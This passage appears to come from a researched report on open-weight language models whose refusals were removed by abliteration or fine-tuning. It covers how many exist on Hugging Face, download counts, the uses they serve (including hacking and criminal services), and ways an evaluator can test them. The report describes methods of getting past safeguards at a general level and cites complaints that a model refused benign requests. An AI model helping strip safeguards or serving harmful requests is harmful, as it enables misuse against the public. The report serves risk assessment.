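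Removing refusals can change which model refuses more. Before abliteration, the SmolLM2 version trained on safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts of any version that Agnihotri and colleagues tested. Afterwards it answered many of them, while the version trained with all the safety data still refused most. A comparison of the original releases would have ranked the version whose refusals were easier to remove higher.

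## How many modified versions exist and how often they are downloaded

Users can download models whose refusals someone else has already removed. Hugging Face hosts several thousand separately made versions of this kind and more than twice as many repackaged copies. By September 2025, the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's catalogue had a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one popular original release, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

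### Four counts of one site

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise missing safeguards. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues began with a similar search, then trained a classifier on how models are related, such as which model a developer started from and which data they used. The classifier could flag a model as "uncensored" even if its description didn't mention missing safeguards.

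The most recent full survey is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched by keyword, collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted, and used GPT-5 to sort the results. The fourth count, from the NPR article *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News), covers only abliterated models.

| Survey | Period | Search method | What it counted | Result |
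|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To 1 July 2025 | Keywords and model names, then a classifier | Repositories, including copies and some original releases | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | To 9 September 2025 | Keywords | Repositories, including copies | 8,608, with 43.1 million tracked downloads |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keywords and known accounts, then GPT-5 | Modified models and repackaged copies, separately | 3,471 modified models and 8,164 copies |
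| WXXI News | May 2026 | Hugging Face listings, method not given | Abliterated models | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

NPR reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models now outnumber versions modified in other ways. It is unclear from the article whether the figure of 6,000 also comes from NCITE.

### Why the counts differ

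Lin and colleagues found 11,598 entries, while 10a Labs counted 3,471. Most of the difference comes from compressed copies that other people make and post in their own repositories. These copies make up 8,647, or about three-quarters, of the entries Lin and colleagues found. Excluding them leaves 2,951. The comparable figure from 10a Labs, whose survey ended eight months later, is 4,018, which adds 547 merged models to the 3,471.

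The smaller numbers are better for judging how much choice a determined user has, because a compressed copy is only another way to run the same version. Compressed copies do keep the modification, though. In a small sample, Lin and colleagues found that they answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the versions they came from.

Lin and colleagues also count original releases that they judged to lack proper safeguards, and downloads of those are not evidence of demand for modified versions. Their three most-downloaded "uncensored" models are all original releases from the French company Mistral, and four more of the top ten come from the research group EleutherAI. Those seven had 72.6 million downloads, roughly 40% of the total of about 179 million implied by the average of 15,461 downloads per model. The abstract's example of a model with over 19 million installs is Mistral's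 own 7-billion-parameter release.

Keyword searches can both overcount and undercount models with weakened refusals. Sokhansanj's list includes "roleplay", which finds models built for fiction or companionship whose makers may not have changed the models' refusals. A search for "uncensored" and similar words can miss versions with neutral names. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes a reworked model that answers more freely because a researcher undid part of its later training. A keyword search would also miss models whose refusals weakened by accident during harmless fine-tuning.

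GPT-5 discarded 5,367 (30.3%) of the 17,727 candidates that 10a Labs had collected, judging them to be irrelevant search results. Nobody compared its decisions with a person's, so it is unknown how many of the 12,360 entries it kept were mistakes, or how many modified versions it discarded.

Lin and colleagues tested their classifier on a set of known examples, and about 99% of the models it labelled uncensored really were. The examples were fairly easy, because they were either models that a directory or their own makers described as uncensored, or models from established organisations that mentioned safety training. The classifier still mistook Meta's Llama-3.2-1B for an uncensored model. The team also sent harmful prompts to 84 of the models it had found and reports that all 84 were uncensored, although they answered only 69% of the prompts on average.

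The figures for abliterated models look the furthest apart. Lin and colleagues found 548 in July 2025, and NPR reported over 6,000 less than a year later. Abliteration became more common, but part of the difference probably comes from copies, which Lin's team put in a separate category. If NPR's figure includes copies at the ratio 10a Labs found, it represents about 1,800 separately made versions.

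### What a download count records

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, usually a small configuration file that software reads when it loads a model. Requests that only ask for information about the file also count. Download counts therefore don't measure how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a freshly rented machine every morning can add a download a day, while someone who saves the model and uses it for a year adds one.

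Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, a file format designed for home computers. A GGUF repository often holds the same model at several levels of compression, and each file counts separately, so a person who downloads a repository with ten files adds ten downloads. Hugging Face says most people download only one file. Still, 53.5% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's catalogue contain GGUF files, so any overcounting would affect a large part of it.

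Other problems make the counts too low. Sokhansanj could not get download figures for 837 repositories, nearly a tenth of his catalogue. A model can also show zero downloads after people have fetched its weights if the repository lacks the file that Hugging Face counts, or if the software they use skips that file, according to an answer on the site's forum in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded all-time totals daily reported that they can fall from one day to the next.

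The download counts leave out sites other than Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other model-sharing sites and found 3,826 of their entries, or 33%, on at least one of them, including 1,670 on ModelScope, a Chinese site. Sokhansanj considers such sites far less popular than Hugging Face and says that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. These accounts may be compatible, since some of the 1,670 are probably ordinary original releases. Leaving out Ollama, a catalogue for people who run models at home, may be a bigger omission. In applications built on modified versions, 10a Labs found three times as many mentions of Ollama as of direct downloads from Hugging Face.

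Download counts also exclude use through hosted services. The excluded use is mostly of the original releases, because many services host Llama and DeepSeek models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

### About 2% of a very large total

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to study 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads are about 2% of that total.

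The percentage is rough because the two totals follow different rules. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per person per model per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Sokhansanj's figure would be lower under those rules. But the 2.2 billion also includes image generators, text classifiers and many other models that people wouldn't ask for help with a weapon. If that total covered only chat models, the modified versions' share would be higher than 2%, perhaps much higher.

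Automated downloads also distort the comparison. Longpre and colleagues cite a popular program whose automatic tests repeatedly download a small, old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Software developers are more likely to use a well-known original in such tests than a stranger's modified version. The ratio of people downloading Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to people downloading the modified versions may therefore be lower than the ratio of downloads, which is 38.4 million to 43.1 million.

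A later draft of *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse, and warns that they don't directly measure use. If use were proportional to downloads, a 2% share would hardly affect the average user's experience, as the earlier calculation for GPT-oss 120B showed.

But that calculation needs the share for one particular model, and a site-wide average can't supply it, because modified versions may be far more popular for some models than for others. Longpre and colleagues trace each derived model back to its original and credit its downloads to the original's developer. Applying this method to modified versions alone would give the proportion of each original's downloads that go to versions with weakened refusals. None of the four surveys reports that proportion.

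The share hardly matters to a determined user. Even if only one in a hundred of the 43 million downloads came from a different person, about 430,000 people would have downloaded something from Sokhansanj's catalogue.

### A few accounts supply most of the downloads

Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts offering modified versions. The top five accounts had 60.6% of the tracked downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. The most active account had 1,593 repositories and over 9.2 million downloads, 21.5% of the total.

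His abstract gives the first of these figures as the share of the top 5% of accounts. That can't be right, because 5% of 1,303 is 65 accounts, and the top 20 already had 85.8%. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also wrongly describes the 60% as a share of models instead of downloads.

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that make modified versions by removing refusals and at least 1,011 that repackage those versions. Only 24% of the makers also repackage, and 61% of makers posted a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussion threads.

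Modified versions have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, but a few versions account for most of the copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. The remaining versions averaged about two, and many probably have none.

Longpre and colleagues found that accounts that compress and adapt other developers' models have become popular across the whole site, not only for modified versions. One community account had 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. People repackage ordinary models because the originals are too big for their computers, and this repackaging also spreads modified versions.

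Sokhansanj reports that 47.5% of repositories showed signs of compression and that these had 10.1% of the tracked downloads, or about 4.3 million. The 10.1% is probably too low, because he inferred compression from labels and didn't check the files. The most active account in his data, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest repackager, had 9.2 million downloads, so more than half of these must have gone to entries that his script didn't recognise as compressed. Compressed copies could well account for a large part of the tracked downloads.

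### What a takedown removes

Hugging Face's moderators can delete a model, but according to Lin and colleagues they rely on users to report it. About 16.5% of the entries the team found carried a warning label for sensitive content.

10a Labs argues that taking down one modified version achieves little because copies survive in other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. This follows fairly directly from the number of copies, at least for popular versions. The evidence from an actual removal is weaker. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest repackager disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says the models are still available elsewhere but doesn't report searching for them. It also doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

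That disappearance removed at most about 11% of the known copies. It didn't remove the versions the account had made them from, and other repackagers may have copied many of the same versions. A search for other copies of the models behind those 936 entries could show whether they did.

The concentration among repackagers might give Hugging Face some influence over availability. 10a Labs suggests that changes affecting a few repackagers would reduce availability more than action against individual makers would. That seems right for casual users, who may not know how to compress a model. But other people can take over the work. Sokhansanj notes that the number of repositories kept growing even though one of the best-known repackagers had become less active.

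Anyone who still has the original release can repeat the edit. Arditi and colleagues calculated a cost of a few dollars in one case. The developer of one abliteration tool told NPR that he was working to keep it available if sites like Hugging Face take abliterated models down. A takedown could therefore do little to stop determined users, though it could inconvenience many casual ones.

### Nearly four times as many new versions a month

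A tool released in late 2025 automated most of the work of making modified versions. By 10a Labs' count, people posted about 89 new modified versions a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. None of the versions posted in October 2025 were made with the tool. In November, 132 were, more than half of that month's total, and the share was 54% in the first months of 2026.

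The tool probably didn't cause the whole increase. If 54% of the 338 monthly versions came from it, about 155 a month did not, which is still well above the earlier average of 89. Other methods may have become more popular at the same time, or the rate may already have been higher than 89 just before the tool appeared, since that figure is an average over almost two years. On these numbers, the tool accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The true share would be lower if some of its users would otherwise have used another method, and higher if some of the 21% of modified versions with no stated method were made with the tool.

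The number of accounts making modified versions rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About half of the tool's users posted only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. One account used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days.

Growth looks smaller when copies are included. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new entries of all kinds in March 2025, and 10a Labs reports a peak of 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. The comparison is loose because the two searches differ, but it suggests that people may not have repackaged many of the extra versions, and perhaps that few people wanted them.

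Nobody has tested how well most of these versions work. Compliance varied widely even among the 20 that Sokhansanj tested, and an automated tool could produce large numbers of good or bad versions, so a fourfold rise in uploads doesn't mean that a determined user has four times as many good options. It may matter more that people now modify less popular models that nobody would have modified before.

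### Which original releases people modify

Based on 10a Labs' percentages, the Llama model line from Meta and the Qwen line from Alibaba each account for roughly 30% of the modified models and copies. Chinese models made up 1% of new entries at the start of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since been between 43% and 51%.

Sokhansanj saw the same shift. Qwen models made up 16.6% of the entries in his catalogue from before March 2025 and 32.1% of later ones, while the share of Google's Gemma models rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. 10a Labs attributes the rise of Chinese models to availability, saying that people modify Qwen because it is a widely used open-weight line, not because they prefer Chinese models.

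The share of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, although Microsoft kept releasing new ones. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. A count of uploads can't show that, because people may have been less interested in Phi. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to try removing Phi's refusals and measure the result, as FAR.AI did for Llama and Qwen.

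Small models are modified most often. Of the entries 10a Labs found, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the models in Sokhansanj's catalogue also cluster around 8 billion. Models of this size fit on a good home graphics card. GPT-oss 120B and the other large open-weight models near the top of recent refusal rankings need far more memory, so the total number of uploads is a poor guide to how many modified versions of those models exist.

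### Does removal take only days?

People often claim that someone strips the safeguards from open-weight models within days of their release, and this is true of at least one prominent model. OpenAI released GPT-oss on 5 August 2025, and a public model catalogue lists a modified copy dated 7 August.

GPT-oss may have been modified unusually quickly, however, because it attracted enormous attention and its smaller version, with 20 billion parameters, was small enough for hobbyists to work with. The date is also only when somebody first posted a copy labelled as modified. That copy may still have refused many requests or given poor answers, in which case a useful one would have taken longer to appear.

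None of the four surveys reports how long after a model's release a modified version usually appears. Sokhansanj noticed that the number of new modified versions often jumped after major releases, including Llama 2 in July 2023, but he counted by month, too coarsely to distinguish two days from three weeks. The account that covered 72 model families in 79 days averaged almost one a day. That shows how quickly one person can work, but some of those models may have been out for months or years.

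Most of the dates needed to measure how soon modified versions follow the originals are public. Hugging Face records when each repository appeared, and 10a Labs used those dates for its monthly totals. Comparing each original model's date with that of its earliest modified version would give the typical delay and show whether it shrank after the automated tool appeared.

The claim is least certain for very large models. FAR.AI had trouble abliterating the largest Llama, and Hadley is unsure whether the method works at a trillion parameters. Few hobbyists have the hardware to edit such a model or check the result, so it seems plausible that a good public version would take weeks or months to appear, though no published dates confirm this. The delay would not affect the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study, who does not need to wait for a public version.

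## Who uses modified versions, and for what

Most modified versions run on private computers, where nobody else can see what people ask, so evidence about their use comes mainly from public code, advertisements and forum posts. These show people using the models for general chatbots, sexual role-play and hacking tools. 10a Labs, Lin and colleagues, and NPR report no cases in which someone used a modified version to make a biological or chemical weapon.

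### What people build with them

10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 44,705 candidate projects. An AI classifier narrowed these to 1,643 applications that run an uncensored model, use one by default or recommend one.

| Type of application | Share of the 1,643 |
|---|---|
| General uncensored chatbots | 37% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 16% |
| Document processing | 16% |
| Sexual role-play | 5% |
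| Sexual storytelling | 1% |
| Malware generators | Under 1% (nine applications) |
| Other uses, including coding tools | About 25% |

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It counted none as benign, not even a program for summarising documents, so "ambiguous" doesn't mean "suspicious".

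The malicious class is also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include erotic fiction. Even if every cybersecurity tool and malware generator were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be neither. Nobody compared the classifier's labels with human labels.

In a smaller 2025 study, Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of models they had identified as uncensored, and two security professionals spent seven days reading the 1,045 results. They found 229 applications that used such a model, and judged most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs' figure of 25% may be higher partly because of a real change, since its data run to March 2026, but the two teams also used different search terms and definitions.

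Few of the applications seem to be popular. GitHub users can bookmark a project by giving it a star, and the 1,643 applications had just over 11,600 stars in total. A group of 109 applications built on one maker's models had 4,264 of those, and the rest averaged about five each. Stars are a crude measure of use, because a tool that a criminal uses every day may have none.

### Ease of installation

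According to 10a Labs, the number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025 and coincided with improvements to Ollama, the catalogue for people who run models at home. The automated tool that multiplied the supply of modified models appeared months after the rise began.

One family of modified models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's inclusion in Ollama's catalogue, which lets developers install it with one command. Developers apparently choose models that are easy to install and ignore most of the thousands of alternatives.

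That explanation is plausible, but 10a Labs didn't compare the growth with that of ordinary AI applications on GitHub. If those also increased about fivefold, the rise may have had little to do with modified models in particular.

### Criminal services

Lin and colleagues also looked for uncensored models behind commercial websites. They began with 853 web applications, taken from seven directories, that advertised uncensored services, and judged that 188 of them probably offered uncensored text. By checking settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, they identified the models that 65 of these were running. Fifty-two of those 65 used at least one open-weight model that the team classed as uncensored.

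Of the 52 services, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling. Some offered more than one. Lin and colleagues call 43 of them malicious because they count sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime. Much of that material is legal between adults in many countries, so the 10 hacking services are a better guide than the 43 to what most people would call cybercrime. Two of the seven directories list only erotic chatbots, which inflates the share of role-play.

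Some of the role-play is abusive. Lin and colleagues describe a service with over 14,000 active users that ran two modified models under new names. They cite reporting that it hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such prompts and had begun to remove them, but users found ways around the rules. It also offered closed models to paying members, so it isn't certain which model answered these prompts.

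The team then searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models. Of 16,106 listings, it kept the 32 that were about such models. Twenty advertised applications for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. Thirty-two is probably an undercount, because a search for model names would miss sellers who don't disclose the underlying model.

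NPR also reports an exchange that the AI security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum. A user wanted help getting past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and someone recommended an automated tool for abliteration. NPR doesn't say whether the user followed the advice or deceived anyone.

An "uncensored" service doesn't necessarily run a modified version. Two of the services advertised on the forums claimed to use GPT-J-6B, an early EleutherAI model that had no refusal training to remove. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* links another service to xAI's Grok. An executive quoted in the article says AI help with cybercrime costs $12.99 a month. Criminals can evidently get this help without modified models, and counting "uncensored" products overstates how much modified versions contribute.

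### Paying for access

In September 2026, TechCrunch reported on a company that sells access to modified versions of leading open-weight models. According to SC Media's (2026) summary of the report, customers can send requests through a web browser or connect their own software. They need no technical knowledge of how models work and no powerful computer, so they can use models too large to run at home. Most of the modified versions that people download are small enough for a home graphics card, whereas the company's main product is based on GLM-5.3, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models.

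The company began selling its modified version of GLM-5.3 on the last day of August, the same month Z.ai released the original, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. A delay before good downloadable modified versions of very large models appear may therefore protect less than it seems to, because customers can rent one in the meantime. The company claims that its edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged, but Fafuła's experiments with smaller models are a reason to doubt that the edit changed only the model's refusals.

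Wright (2026) reported in Gizmodo that the company released a cheaper model on 23 October, this time a modified version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. At the time, website operators were rushing to fix newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Wright points out the bad timing but reports no attack that used the company's models.

Paid access to modified models has some precedent. Most of the 52 services Lin and colleagues found charged their users. 10a Labs describes another company that commissioned a modified version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and charges $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Other people made 73 repackaged copies of that version, so the paid service also led to more copies being available for download.

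The provider of a hosted service can monitor use and cut people off, as the developer of a closed model can, so hosting could in principle restore some of the control that is lost when people download weights. But according to SC Media, the company in TechCrunch's report had no robust identity checks, and it advertises that it keeps no record of inputs or outputs. If that is true, an investigator may find little afterwards.

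A spokesperson for the service told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and SC Media reports that the service is working on preventing violence. Customers can also add their own restrictions. But Wright reports that TechCrunch found the service agreed to write code for stealing saved browser passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. This finding doesn't establish that the biological answer was correct.

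The company's co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects that American companies are selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

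The co-founder's argument would be stronger if the company checked who its customers were. Without such checks, an attacker gets the same service as a defender. Skilled attackers may gain little, since they could modify the model themselves, but the service makes a much larger difference to people who couldn't.

### Why people want fewer refusals

Security testers often have to imitate attackers, for example by writing a convincing fraudulent email to see whether a company's staff would fall for it. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms find modified models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that modified models can also help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism centre NCITE suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

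AI safety researchers need them too. FAR.AI, OpenAI and RAND all had to remove refusals to learn what their test models could do.

Other people want answers to harmless questions. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused benign requests about cybersecurity and biology. LatchBio's findings on blocked routine research give these complaints some support. A biologist whose harmless requests are refused has an ordinary reason to try a modified version, although an original release that rarely refuses might work just as well.

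Fiction and companionship account for a large part of the demand. Writers of violent or sexual stories can run into refusals even when nobody could be harmed. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 uncensored models in their study for stated purposes. About 44% of the descriptions listed general uncensored content, 30% listed sexual role-play, and under 4% listed offensive cybersecurity. The ten categories of purpose didn't include biological or chemical weapons, though a maker who intended that use would be unlikely to advertise it.

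Some makers of modified versions object in principle to AI companies deciding what a model may discuss. The creator of one abliteration tool told NPR that a very small group of companies makes these decisions, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, a well-known maker says he doesn't oppose safeguards but thinks they should be the responsibility of whoever provides a service to the public.

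It makes sense for a company that builds a children's tutor or a medical assistant to put safeguards in its own product, because it knows its users better than the model's developer does. Those safeguards don't affect a person who runs the model alone and wants no restrictions.

These uses make it hard to infer a user's intent from a download or a subscription. No survey estimates how many users fall into each group. The figures for applications and model descriptions measure what people make and advertise, not what users ask the models.

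### Evidence of biological and chemical misuse

In the NPR article's closest example to a weapons case, someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit. The article doesn't identify the model or confirm that the person used one.

In September 2026, Anthropic researchers used abliteration and other techniques to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, then tested whether the modified model would decline ethically dubious requests. Wright reports that it failed every test. Anthropic then gave a broader warning that governments and other groups would probably use models like it to cause real harm. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it based this forecast on laboratory tests. The terrorism pilot that Hadley reported also measured only answers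 to test requests and did not study what terrorists do.

The lack of a documented biological or chemical case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The provider of a closed model may notice a suspicious conversation and can give the records to the police. Someone who runs a modified version offline leaves no such records with a provider, so investigators would probably learn of it only by seizing the computer or getting a confession. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with safeguards in place. Known cases may involve closed models more often partly because using them leaves better evidence.

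Successful biological attacks are very rare, so a few years without a known case would be unsurprising even if modified models had made an attack somewhat more likely. But the absence of known cases is evidence against the strong claim that easy access to these models quickly leads to attacks, since people had downloaded them tens of millions of times by September 2025.

### From an answer to a finished experiment

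A person who gets an answer about biology still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help with that work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence.

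The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
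| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture rates differed significantly, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it.

The models' safety classifiers (their outer filters) were off during the trial. Their trained refusals presumably remained, so the trial did not quite test models that refuse nothing. But blocked requests are unlikely to explain the poor completion rate, so the result is easier to interpret than that of Reflection AI's planning trial.

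Poor help or difficult manual work often held people back in Hong's trial. The models gave useful step-by-step guidance for growing cells, but they frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

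A compliance rate would have counted many of those wrong answers as compliant. Effective dangerous capability would exclude some of them, but it does not measure whether a novice can follow a correct answer in the lab.

People in the AI group still got further on average, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the trial doesn't show that AI help is useless. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

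So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, roughly ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, and that difference would not have been statistically significant. A doubling could matter a lot if thousands of people tried. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who would make fewer mistakes in the lab and might notice when a model was wrong.

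The closed models in the trial are now more than a year old. NPR cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, the best open-weight models of late 2026 should be at least as capable as those in the trial, and a modified version would also answer harmful requests more readily. Nobody has published a laboratory trial that gives novices such a version.

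## How an evaluator can include modified versions

An evaluator can account for modified versions in four ways. It can test only the original release and say so, also test the most downloaded modified version, use one standard method to remove refusals from every open-weight model, or rely on the developer's own worst-case test. These designs measure different things, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

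Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can fully assess the risks of an open-weight model without testing it after tampering, but that the field does not yet have a standard way to run such tests.

### Four designs

Testing only the original release takes little work, and anyone can repeat the test because the published weights don't change. The result describes what people get when they run the model as the developer published it. The evaluator should run the weights directly, since a hosting service's filter can add refusals, and should state that the score applies only to the original release. It could also report the most that modification could add to the score, which takes no further testing to work out.

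Including the most-downloaded modified version of each model shows what a person can get with no skill beyond downloading and running a file. It requires one more test run per model. But the evaluator doesn't control the version it tests. The uploader may have trained the model on other material or damaged it, and may later replace or delete the file. The most popular version isn't necessarily the most compliant, and download counts are only a rough guide to popularity. A newly released model may not have a modified version worth testing.

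An evaluator can get the cleanest comparison by using one standard method to remove the refusals from every open-weight model in a secure setting. The evaluator then knows exactly what changed, as Dombrowski and colleagues did in their before-and-after experiments. The main weakness is that a method may work better on some models than on others. For example, an evaluator who used only Agnihotri and colleagues' simple edit would have judged Qwen3 14B more robust than it probably is.

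A fixed budget is therefore fairer than a fixed method. The evaluator would try the same short list of methods on every model, with the same computing time for each, and report the result of whichever method worked best on that model. *TamperBench* worked roughly this way. The list has to be short because, as Casper and colleagues point out, testing every possible attack would take far too much computing power.

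Model size also limits what an evaluator can modify. The toolkit that Dombrowski and colleagues published can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server. Beam, with 501 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion, exceed that limit.

An outside evaluator needs almost no resources to rely on the developer's worst-case test, which covers an attacker with far more money and skill than most. But outsiders can't repeat the test or decide what it covers. OpenAI adopted only about half of the 17 changes that METR recommended, including two of the six about additional tests.

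Few developers publish tests of what their models can do after tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded language model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported such a test, for GPT-oss. The others may have run tests without reporting them, but a comparison of these families based on published results would include only GPT-oss.

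| Design | Question it answers | Cost to the evaluator | Repeatability | Realism | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release only | What does an ordinary user get? | Low | High | High for ordinary users, low for determined ones | Low |
| Most-downloaded modified version | What can someone get by downloading a file? | Low to moderate | Poor, unless the evaluator keeps the file | High for users with little skill | Publicity for the version tested |
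| One standard removal for every model | How much do refusals hide in each model? | Moderate to high, rising with model size | High among evaluators who share the method | Moderate, since nobody else uses these copies | New modified weights that could leak |
| Developer's worst-case test | What could a well-funded attacker get? | Low, though high for the developer | Poor | High for skilled attackers | Dangerous weights in the developer's hands |

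To rank open-weight models on harmful biology requests, an evaluator with a limited budget would probably do best to test each original release, then remove refusals from every model with the same standard method and test again. The evaluator could also test downloaded modified versions of a few popular models to see whether its own versions behave like the public ones, which may refuse more often.

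### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example with invented numbers, an evaluator compares Model A, which is open-weight, with Model B, which is closed. The original release of Model A complies with 10% of harmful requests. Its modified version, which accounts for 3% of the model's downloads, complies with 85%. Model B complies with 20%.

To estimate what the average user gets from A, the evaluator can weight each version by its share of downloads:

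0.97 × 10% + 0.03 × 85% = 12.25%

On this measure A still looks safer than B. The modified version would need more than 13% of downloads before A's average passed 20%.

The calculation assumes that people who download the modified version ask for the same things as everyone else. If each of them sent ten times as many harmful requests, the modified version would receive about 24% of all the harmful requests sent to A, and A would comply with about 28% of them. A would then look worse than B. Nobody has the data to tell which assumption is more accurate, so a download-weighted rate shouldn't be the main figure.

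A determined user would go straight to the modified version, so for that person A complies with 85% of requests and B with 20%. The usefulness of the answers also depends on what each model knows. Suppose A answers half the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge correctly, whether or not its refusals have been removed, and B answers 80% correctly. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives each model's effective dangerous capability.

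| | A, original release | A, modified version | B, plain requests | B, after equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10% | 85% | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effective dangerous capability | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The modified version of A scores 0.425 and B scores 0.16. But in this comparison, one user has a modified model, while the other asks B plainly and accepts its refusals. If the same effort spent on jailbreaks raised B's compliance above about 53%, B would score higher than the modified version of A. At 60% compliance, B would score 0.48.

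The evaluator has to decide what question the comparison should answer before choosing which result to use. Whatever the question, the evaluator should report the original and modified results in separate columns, so that readers can see both how a model behaves as released and how easily that behavior changes.

The evaluator should also report compliance and accuracy in separate rows, even when publishing the two multiplied together. A model that complies with 85% of requests and gets 50% of its answers right has the same combined score, 0.425, as one that complies with 50% and gets 85% right. The first model's developer could help most by making refusals harder to remove, and the second's by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

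### Equal effort on closed models

An outsider can attack a closed model by jailbreaking it, splitting a harmful question into harmless parts, or using the provider's fine-tuning service, if it offers one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a critique of restrictions on open models, cites research in which fine-tuning removed the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and the open-weight Llama 2. An evaluator could set the same limits on money and staff time for every model and report the best result for each.

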